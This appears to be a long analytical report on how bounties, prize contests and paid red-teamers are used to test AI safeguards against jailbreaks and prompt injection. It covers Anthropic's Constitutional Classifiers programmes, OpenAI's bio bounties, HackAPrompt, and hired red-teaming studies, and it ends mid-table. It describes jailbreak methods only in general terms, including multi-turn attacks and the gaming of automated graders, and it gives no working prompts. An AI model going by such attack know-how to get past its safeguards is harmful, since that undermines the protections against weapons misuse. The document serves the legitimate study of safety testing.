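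Brokers pay more than companies do for a flaw because it stays secret and usable. If the finder sells it to the company instead, the company fixes it and the finder can take public credit, which many finders want. Brokers buy only a narrow range of attacks, so most people in bounty programmes have nothing to sell them. Higher bounties can therefore compete with brokers' offers for a few very serious flaws, but they are unlikely to affect what happens to other flaws.

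Some indirect evidence suggests that outside buyers matter. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, has argued that criminals can make money more easily from a flaw in a bank than from one in a social network, so banks should receive fewer reports. In the HackerOne data, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than those in most other industries. But financial companies may have better security, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference is statistically significant.

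### Reports written by AI

Until recently, a bug report was a sign that somebody had spent time writing it, but language models can now produce plausible reports quickly. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and submit, and 1% of such reports earn $500. Each report earns $5 on average, so the sender has an incentive to submit as many as possible, and a higher reward strengthens that incentive. The company then has to read 99 worthless reports for every real flaw.

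Several companies restricted their bug bounties in 2026. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In August, Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). That bounty was one of the two programmes that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, so researchers cannot simply repeat their study with new data.

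The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, told heise online that he hoped this would reduce the number of reports. But he writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were soon arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. Nearly all of them involved AI, but they were much better than before. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024.

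On those figures, curl was receiving roughly four times as many real vulnerability reports as in 2024, and paying nothing for them. Removing the reward may have discouraged some of the worst reports, but the tools were also improving, and the two effects can't be separated. The number of flaws people find depends on how much effort it takes to look as well as on the reward, and a drop in that effort can easily outweigh a change in the reward.

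Google responded by cutting the base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500, paying more for flaws that attackers could reach and exploit, and asking for short reports with proof instead of long explanations, according to SecurityWeek. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that companies have good reason to do this because AI makes possible flaws easy to find, so a report is valuable mainly if it reduces the work of confirming and fixing a real one.

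Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 people in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and expected to pay more in 2026 despite cutting individual rewards. HackerOne's payouts rose by 26% in the first half of 2026. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that routine flaws will earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. In a HackerOne survey, 68% of respondents said that AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. HackerOne sells bounty programmes and has an interest in this account, but the account is consistent with how Google changed its rewards.

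The number of reports is now a poor measure of either effort or discovery. A programme that gets 300 reports, 15% of them valid, learns of 45 flaws. If it gets 1,000 reports and only 4.5% are valid, it still learns of 45 flaws but has to read more than three times as many reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* recommends that anyone who publishes results from AI tools state how many reports they submitted and how much engineering work went into the tool.

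### What carries over to AI safeguards

Large rewards probably attract skilled people to difficult AI targets too. On HackerOne, the top 7% of participants submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports, and a few entrants were similarly important in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection contest. A developer who triples the prize for a universal jailbreak will probably attract a few additional skilled testers rather than a much larger group.

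The elasticities are harder to apply to AI red teaming because they are based on counts of distinct flaws. A software flaw usually has a location in the code, so a company can tell when two people have found the same one. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness or different ones. If a company pays for each new wording, a higher reward will bring more reports whether or not they reveal new weaknesses.

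The severity of a jailbreak can also be hard to judge, because the harm depends on where people use the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute listed this as an open question when they supported bounties for safeguard bypasses. The agencies also asked what incentives such programmes should offer and how developers should fix the weaknesses people find.

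A good software patch removes the flaw, so when reports decline over the years, the easy flaws may well be gone. But a reworded jailbreak can survive a repair, so fewer reports about a model may only mean that testers have lost interest. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. A company that pays for one may therefore be helping its competitors, which gives each company a reason to offer less than the discovery is worth to all of them together.

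Finally, a software company can look at brokers' prices to see roughly what it is competing with, but Crowdfense's price list, as TrendAI reproduces it, has no entry for jailbreaks. Someone who wants a jailbreak for their own use will keep it private, since reporting it could stop it working. Others want an audience, and they can post a jailbreak online the day they find it. It may keep working for some time after that.

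## Bounties and prize contests for breaking AI safeguards

The most detailed results from bounties on AI safeguards come from Anthropic, which has tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers since 2024. These models screen users' messages and the main model's replies, and block exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Between tests, Anthropic improved the classifiers but also changed the rewards, the questions and the help it gave testers. Any of these changes could have affected the number of successful attacks.

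### The first programme

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single method. Eight hundred people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 became active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

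An answer passed if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Payment rose with the number of questions a report answered, so participants could earn money without finding a universal jailbreak. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit a report once after learning which of its answers had passed.

No participant got answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant had answers to more than six, even with all their reports combined.

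The researchers estimated effort from usage logs. They divided time into short blocks, counted every block in which a participant sent at least one query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary comes from the low end of that interval. The mean estimate works out to about 26 hours per participant, and the interval to between 18 and 41 hours.

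Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. That is about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 because the hours worked are uncertain. An experienced security professional could probably earn more elsewhere. Few participants will have earned the average, because those whose attacks failed got nothing beyond the survey fee.

This null result is less impressive than the hours of red teaming make it seem. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so participants faced a much stricter safeguard than Anthropic could have sold. Payment also stopped increasing once answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with a larger incentive.

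However, some of the successes were weaker than they looked. Many of the highest-scoring answers contained the terms the automated grader checked for, but too little information to act on. Participants had an incentive to satisfy the grader, which turned out to be easier than beating the classifiers.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to an error in how it had deployed the classifiers. The researchers didn't count it because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

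### A public demo with a late prize

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated system to the public for a week. Entrants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, working through them one level at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that the company updated during the demo, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the post shows that 339 people passed the first level, so the participant count may exclude those who failed it.

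The demo began on 3 February without a prize. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one entrant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic.

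| | First programme | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Payment per hour | $20 | $15 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The $55,000 includes $25,000 that Anthropic decided to pay only after the demo, to the two winners who hadn't qualified for the announced prizes. The $30,000 that entrants could have known about while working comes to $8 an hour, and for the first two days they had no reason to expect any payment.

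### Whether the prize caused the breaks

Nobody cleared the demo before Anthropic announced the prize, and four entrants did so afterwards. The timing suggests that something changed during the week, though not necessarily because of the prize. If each of the four breaks had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%.

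But the prize was available from the third day. If it had simply raised the chance of a break from then on, each break would have been equally likely to fall on any of the last five days, and the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been (2/5)⁴, or 2.6%. These calculations assume that the four breaks were independent and that each day was equally busy, and neither is certain. Still, the late breaks look more like the result of accumulated work. Entrants had to get through seven levels before they could attempt the eighth, and they could use what they had learned on each one. The prize may have persuaded some of them to start or continue a long attempt that succeeded three days later, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish that effect from ordinary learning.

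The demo was also easier to beat because an automated grader told entrants whether an answer had enough detail to pass. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answer by following it, which is much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have watched for accounts that kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as it found them.

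The first programme also cannot serve as a no-prize comparison, because it offered money from the start. It tested a different, stricter system and asked ten questions instead of eight, and Anthropic selected its participants. The difference in outcomes could also be due to chance. If people had found universal jailbreaks in the first programme at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still have been a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. If the borderline jailbreak counts too, the chance falls to 8%.

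Anthropic would have had to offer the prize to a random half of the entrants, then compare how long each half worked and how far they got, to isolate the prize's effect. Anthropic's later summary of this work mentions a bug bounty in which people found one universal jailbreak. That bounty seems to be the demo, and the summary omits the null result from the first programme.

### Four systems and 21 finds

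Anthropic later ran larger bounties on newer versions of the safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The oldest has separate classifiers for what the user sends and what the model writes. The second uses a single "exchange" classifier that reads both together. The third screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute, and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The fourth, which Anthropic calls production-grade, replaces the first-stage classifier with a check on the main model's internal activity.

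Participants again had eight target questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got a system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared vulnerabilities per query because some systems faced far more queries than others.

With so few finds, luck strongly affects the counts. The 95% intervals below assume that finds occur independently and at a steady rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Each interval gives the underlying rates compatible with that count. The last column gives the number of attacks that worked on all eight questions.

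| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | 95% interval | Worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0 |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0 |

All four intervals overlap. A rate of 1.5 finds per 100,000 queries, for instance, is compatible with every one of the counts.

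Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ in robustness, so a direct comparison is useful. If the exchange classifier and the oldest system had the same underlying rate, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of their 15 combined finds about a quarter of the time. In the same comparison for the production-grade system, the chance that it would account for one or none of the 14 combined finds is 15%. According to Anthropic's summary, the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half, but the counts are too small to establish that.

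The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Together they had eight finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four were equally robust, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 finds about 4% of the time. The newer systems are therefore probably more robust as a group than the oldest, but there isn't enough bounty data to rank them against each other. A longer test would have helped, because 600,000 queries would produce about 11 finds at the oldest system's rate, and only three finds in that many queries would have been convincing evidence that a newer system was better.

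Even these calculations may give intervals that are too narrow, because one skilled participant can find several vulnerabilities using the same idea, and those finds aren't independent.

The time people took to find attacks is also inconclusive. Participants reported an average of 27 hours for the four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, and 100 hours for the one against the exchange classifier. High-risk finds against the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the single find against the production-grade system took 30 hours.

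These figures cover only people who succeeded. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the production-grade system, nearly 58 times the 30 hours reported by the one participant who succeeded. The 30 hours are a better guide to how long a capable attacker needs, though a single case is very little evidence. The total is more useful to a company deciding how much testing to pay for.

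### Changing the reward and the rules

Anthropic raised its maximum reward over the series, starting at $15,000 in the first programme. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inviting back earlier participants and accepting new applicants. The maximum was $35,000 by the time it tested the two-stage and production-grade systems.

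For those last two systems, Anthropic also increased rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions. It multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. These changes probably encouraged people to improve a promising attack instead of submitting it early.

The reward changes may also have lowered the number of reported vulnerabilities without any improvement in the safeguards. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of the eight questions. If the reward for an attack that gets six answers falls from $10,000 to $4,000, the person who found it might keep working until it gets all eight, or might decide that the report is no longer worth writing. In the second case, the company records one fewer vulnerability even though the system is as weak as before.

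Anthropic also gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria and clarified what counted as a universal jailbreak, which probably made success easier. It replaced four of the eight target questions, which could have made success much easier or much harder because the questions varied widely in difficulty. In the first programme, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

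The number of queries isn't a fixed measure of effort either. Participants in the earlier campaigns spent credits from an allowance on their queries, but queries in the later campaigns used no credits. People tend to send more queries when each one is free, including ones unlikely to succeed, which lowers the number of finds per query. Participants sent about 114 queries per estimated hour against the production-grade system. Cunningham and colleagues also excluded users whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since they might have been using the free access for something else.

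The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers. There is no similar reason to discount the other changes. A fairer comparison would have put the old and new systems into the same bounty, with the same rewards, and randomly assigned participants to them.

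Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system after 569,000 queries, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort. By Schechter's reasoning, the lack of a winner would suggest that breaking the system cost at least the maximum reward of $35,000. The experts may have spent more than that, or the offer may not have reached or suited them. Either way, the null result is better evidence about the bounty's participants than about the most capable attackers.

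### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar programmes but disclosed much less about them. The first two, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the third, which *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned into a permanent private programme.

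| Opened | Model | Questions to answer | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | Five | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

In the first three programmes, one prompt had to get the model to answer every question, each in a new conversation. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of working on all ten questions but a 33% chance of working on all five. OpenAI may therefore have about tripled a prompt's chance of winning by halving the number of questions, unless it chose harder ones.

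Applicants for the GPT-5 bounty had to submit their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from a list of biology red-teamers it already trusted. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and all communications.

None of the announcements reports a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private red-teaming organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, but gives no outcome for the bounties. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone won, whether OpenAI fixed any weakness a winner found, or how many people tried. The agreement participants signed bars them from disclosing this.

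The increase to $50,000 is weak evidence that a lower offer had drawn no winner. A company following Schechter's approach would raise its offer in that case, and OpenAI raised the reward for GPT-5.5 while that programme was still running. But OpenAI may also have wanted to attract better applicants for a more capable model, or had more money to spend. The announcement describes the increase as part of strengthening its safeguards, which fits all of these explanations.

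OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they worked and the most questions anyone answered. This would not reveal how any attack worked. Anthropic published these figures for its first programme, which makes its null result possible to interpret.

### Contests that pay for volume

Open contests usually pay for many successful attacks rather than one attack that works on everything. Zou and colleagues described a contest, run by the company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, that paid less than $3 for each of roughly 62,000 successful attacks on AI agents. Anthropic's demo paid $13,750 for each of the four entrants who cleared every level.

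These amounts reflect different tasks. Gray Swan's entrants could win by causing any of a long list of policy violations on any of 22 models. The many successes let the organisers compare attacks and models in detail. The demo produced only four complete successes, but these were enough to answer the more specific question of whether one safeguard would hold against persistent outsiders.

Prizes for speed or for the largest number of breaks draw people towards easy targets. If an entrant can break one model in ten minutes and another in five hours, she could break the easy one 30 times in the time it takes to break the hard one. If a contest paid equally for every break, entrants would therefore do very little work on the hard model. A separate prize for each model, or for the first break of each, gives people a reason to spend time on the hard one.

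HackAPrompt began in 2023 as a contest in tricking language models into ignoring their instructions, and collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. A later edition had a track named after the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, and HackAPrompt has published every submission to that track, so other researchers can check the organisers' figures and study failed attacks. They can't do this for OpenAI's bounties. But attackers get the same data, and the prompts become less useful as tests once developers train models on them.

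Contests can also help companies find skilled testers. Valen Tagliabue, who has a background in psychology, won more than $5,000 for first place in the original HackAPrompt. He was later the first to clear all eight levels of Anthropic's demo. A company that invited only people with degrees in chemistry or computer security might have missed him.

A bounty at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in August 2024 paid participants only if they showed that a model's documentation needed to disclose something about its purpose, abilities or hazards. It had 495 participants and targeted OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One surprising reply would rarely be enough to earn money, so the rule favoured systematic evidence over striking examples. The results are not directly comparable with a count of jailbreaks, because a model can have an obvious weakness that its documentation already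 describes.

### Other bounties open in 2026

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews what the largest companies offer. Anthropic's private programme pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions. Applicants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

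Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as a prompt injection that makes its AI take a harmful action, but nothing for jailbreaks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported the same exclusion a year earlier. It also reported that DeepSeek had no bounty and that Meta's covered only privacy and security problems. Someone with a universal jailbreak for one of these companies' models could have reported it, but had no reason to expect payment.

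OpenAI also has a public safety bounty for problems with AI agents, but it only accepts prompt injections that work at least half of the time. This excludes flukes, which staff could spend days trying to reproduce, but it may also exclude serious attacks. An injection that works 10% of the time will hijack about 1,000 agents if 10,000 read the page that contains it. The forum post reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six submissions, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the programme. Without figures for how many people looked for problems, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

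0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla that covers models from several companies, pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. Anthropic's top reward is at least 35 times as large, but it requires a method that works across a whole domain, which 0DIN doesn't ask for. If a typical jailbreak takes five hours to find and write up, 0DIN's reward works out to $100 to $200 an hour, which could easily attract people who wouldn't attempt a universal jailbreak with a small chance of success.

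In July 2026, Anthropic started a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The announcement gives no reward amounts, but it proposes a scale from 0 to 4 for how serious such a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026). The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it.

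The last part of the score depends on how much effort the jailbreak takes. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for this part, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, because more people can use one that is easy to find. It would be a poor basis for setting rewards, because a tester who spent three months on a jailbreak that nobody else could find would score lower than someone who copied one from a public forum. To encourage difficult work, a company would have to reward the finder's effort separately or leave this part out of the score.

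### Who takes part and who stays away

Companies choose many of the people who enter their bounties. For its first programme, Anthropic used an earlier version of Claude to grade applications for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the applicants with the highest scores. Most of them said they had tried jailbreaking before, and some were full-time bug bounty hunters. Screening for ethics makes sense when successful participants may obtain dangerous information, but it removes some of the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Applications also favour people with a track record. The forum post suggests letting newcomers qualify by demonstrating their skill in a test environment without sensitive information.

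More than half of the people Anthropic invited to its first programme never became active, even by its low standard of 15 queries. They may have lacked time, found the task harder than expected, or decided that their chance of being paid was too small.

Rewards were also very unequal among participants. If each of the four people who found a universal jailbreak in the oldest system earned $25,000 for 27 hours' work, that was over $900 an hour. Someone who worked just as long without finding anything received no money. Such a programme appeals to people confident of succeeding but is a poor deal for anyone still learning.

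Confidentiality requirements put off some skilled people. A researcher known as requilence found a flaw that let ChatGPT users see parts of other people's conversations. He reported it directly to OpenAI instead of through its bounty programme because the programme's terms would have stopped him from ever discussing the flaw, even after a fix. This was an ordinary software flaw, not a jailbreak, but OpenAI's biology bounties also require secrecy. Such terms can deter someone who wants public credit even if, as another security expert replied, they are standard for bounty programmes. If a tester thinks publishing her discovery would be worth $10,000 to her career, a $25,000 bounty that requires silence is worth only $15,000 more to her than publishing unpaid.

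Companies have good reason to ask for secrecy about working jailbreaks, since a published method can spread before they fix the vulnerability. The case for permanent secrecy is weaker after the fix. Companies could then allow publication after a set delay, as software companies often do, and withhold only the parts that would still be dangerous.

Others object to keeping the data private at all. Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous jailbreaker with a large following, tried Anthropic's 2025 demo and ran into a fault in its interface. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that he then called for the challenge data to be open to everyone. A higher reward wouldn't answer that objection. HackAPrompt's decision to publish the submissions to the track named after Pliny probably did more to satisfy people who share his view.

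Pliny has also posted jailbreaks publicly while companies were offering money for private reports. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for its open model gpt-oss, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that he published a jailbreak of the model at about the same time. The challenge asked for novel risks, so his jailbreak may not have qualified, but he got an immediate audience without satisfying any judges.

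Public jailbreak claims can be hard to assess. In June 2026, Pliny said he had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepted that someone had got past the model's restriction on cyberattacks. Anthropic said Pliny's examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). A bounty would have specified the questions and the standard for a passing answer, so the two sides could at least have agreed on what counted as a jailbreak.

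When skilled attackers stay away from a bounty because of its terms, it can become much more likely that nobody breaks the safeguard. Suppose only ten people in the world could break it, and each would have an independent 20% chance of success if they entered. If all ten enter, the chance that nobody succeeds is 11%. If six stay away, it rises to 41%, even though the safeguard hasn't changed and all ten can still attack it.

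## How hired red-teamers are chosen, paid and instructed

People who enter a bounty and find nothing usually earn nothing, so many give up early. A developer who wants a set amount of testing can instead hire people and pay them a salary or by the hour, task or successful attack. Each arrangement encourages a different kind of attack.

### Paying by the conversation

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes hiring 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Anthropic found 307 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, and so earn $15 or more. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and earned $20 an hour.

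The instructions were open-ended. Workers had to get a chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", using a few sample topics or their own ideas. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, so they had two chances to find a failure. They rated their own success at the end of each conversation. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking.

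The workers produced 38,961 attacks for at least $60,000 in pay, or roughly $1.50 per attack. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, over 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. The results therefore mostly reflect what about 50 people thought of trying. The comparisons between models held up when the researchers adjusted for differences between workers, but a different 50 people could have produced a quite different overall success rate.

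Judging which attacks had worked was also difficult. Three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations and often disagreed with the attackers and with each other.

Paying crowdworkers by the conversation encouraged volume. Some wrote a template for requesting insults and changed a word or two each time, which earned as much as a new idea. None of them tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic employees, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that the crowdworkers' data didn't include. The employees had salaries and could spend a day on one idea, but they also knew the models better, so their success can't be credited to how they were paid.

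### What each way of paying rewards

Suppose a tester can make ten quick attempts an hour, each with a 1% chance of success, or spend two hours on one careful attempt with a 30% chance. Careful work produces 50% more successes per hour on average. The table shows her average hourly earnings.

| Payment | Quick attempts | Careful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 per attempt | $17 | $0.85 |
| $20 per hour | $20 | $20 |
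| $120 per success | $12 | $18 |

A red-teamer who is paid per attempt loses almost all her income if she works carefully. Hourly pay removes that penalty but gives her no financial reason to persist with a hard problem, so her persistence depends largely on supervision and on how interesting she finds the work. Payment per success favours careful attempts, but she risks earning nothing, and she will choose the easiest targets unless harder targets or more severe findings pay more. A salary works like hourly pay over a longer period, so it suits ideas that take a month to develop, provided the employer doesn't judge staff by how many reports they file.

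*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI hired 127 remote workers, about half of them with bachelor's degrees, to make models break rules such as keeping a PIN secret. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. To get people to work on hard targets, OpenAI added a bonus pot for each combination on top of base pay. It put in $30 for every worker assigned to the combination, and those who succeeded split the pot. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the pot was usually $510.

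A success is worth more when fewer colleagues succeed. The last column of the table below shows the average value of a success, assuming each of the 17 workers has the success rate in the second column.

| System | Tasks on which the worker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Value of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | $83 |
| The same model with extra training | 11.7% | 52 | $226 |
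| Extra training, plus a monitor that checks replies | 7.1% | 43 | $302 |

Guo and colleagues take the higher number of attempts on the two stronger systems as a sign of more effort. That may be right, but people probably stop once they succeed, so harder systems would get more attempts under any payment scheme. The pot was also the same for everyone, so we can't tell from the results what difference the pot made.

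Workers made fewer attempts on the system with the monitor, perhaps because they gave up sooner. If they had made 52 attempts at the same success rate per attempt, they would have succeeded on about 8.6% of tasks. Around a third of the monitor's apparent benefit may therefore come from reduced effort. The rest could be luck, since the two rates amount to about 31 and 19 successes.

Paying workers from a shared pool also discourages them from helping each other. OpenAI wanted this, because shared attacks would make individuals look more capable than they are. The test therefore measures what people can do alone, whereas real attackers post jailbreaks online for others to copy.

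Specialist red-teamers cost more. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, recruited seven experts through a specialist company. The red-teamers worked 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attacks, one every three minutes of work, and 386 succeeded against at least one model, at a cost of $52 per successful attack.

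### Half an hour per attempt

Experienced testers can succeed where automated attacks fail, even in a short time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences built on a small Llama model with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming. Nearly all of their testers had worked on at least three leading language models before those models were released.

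Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could take as many turns with the model as she liked. If she got only a partial answer, a second person started over. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another tester tried. An AI judge then had to agree that the answer was harmful.

The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. In the table, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded. For the fourth defence, CYGNET, the automated figure comes from its developers' tests, so the comparison is less direct.

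| Defence | Requests broken by people | Requests broken by automated attacks | Average time to a human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

Human ingenuity explains only part of the gap. The automated attacks had to work in a single message, while 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn. An automated attack that could use several turns might have done much better. Li and colleagues also point out that human attackers cost far more, so a comparison at equal cost could give a different result.

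The 30-minute limit makes the times hard to interpret. RR resisted human attackers best, yet its average time to a success was the second shortest. The average covers only successes within the limit, so it leaves out requests that would have taken longer, and a strong defence probably has many of those.

More time would probably have produced more successes. Successes spread evenly over the half hour would have taken 15 minutes on average. For LAT and CYGNET the average was higher, so many successes came late. A real attacker may also want only one or two answers rather than 240, and could spend days on them.

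The same researchers ran one test without the time limit, using 43 questions about biology that could be misused and a model altered to remove that knowledge. The testers had no technical background in the subject and had found 30 minutes too short. They spent 240 hours in total, more than five and a half hours per question, and still succeeded less often than against any of the four defences above. Their successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. Together these probably took less than eight hours, so most of the work must have gone into attempts that failed. A developer who allowed only 20 minutes per question would badly underestimate the effort required.

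The testers also differed in skill and experience, which the averages don't show. At least six people worked on each defence. One found that each success against CYGNET took her 10 to 15 minutes longer than against DERTA, while another thought CYGNET could be broken in fairly straightforward ways. Several compared a defence with ones they had attacked earlier, and some had brought methods with them. Testers have had more practice by the time they attack a later defence, which could make it look weaker than an equally good one tested first.

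### What the instructions change

Pay and recruitment vary widely between exercises. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, payments ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. For the $38 session, researchers recruited people in Korea who had experienced the stereotypes the session was meant to find, and that experience may have mattered more than technical skill. Some organizers offered prize money, and some told testers that their work would help keep AI safe. The review classifies the incentives in only 14 of its 38 exercises with human testers, and 12 of those 14 offered money.

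Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added an example request.

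An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the replies, and 20,812 attacks gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
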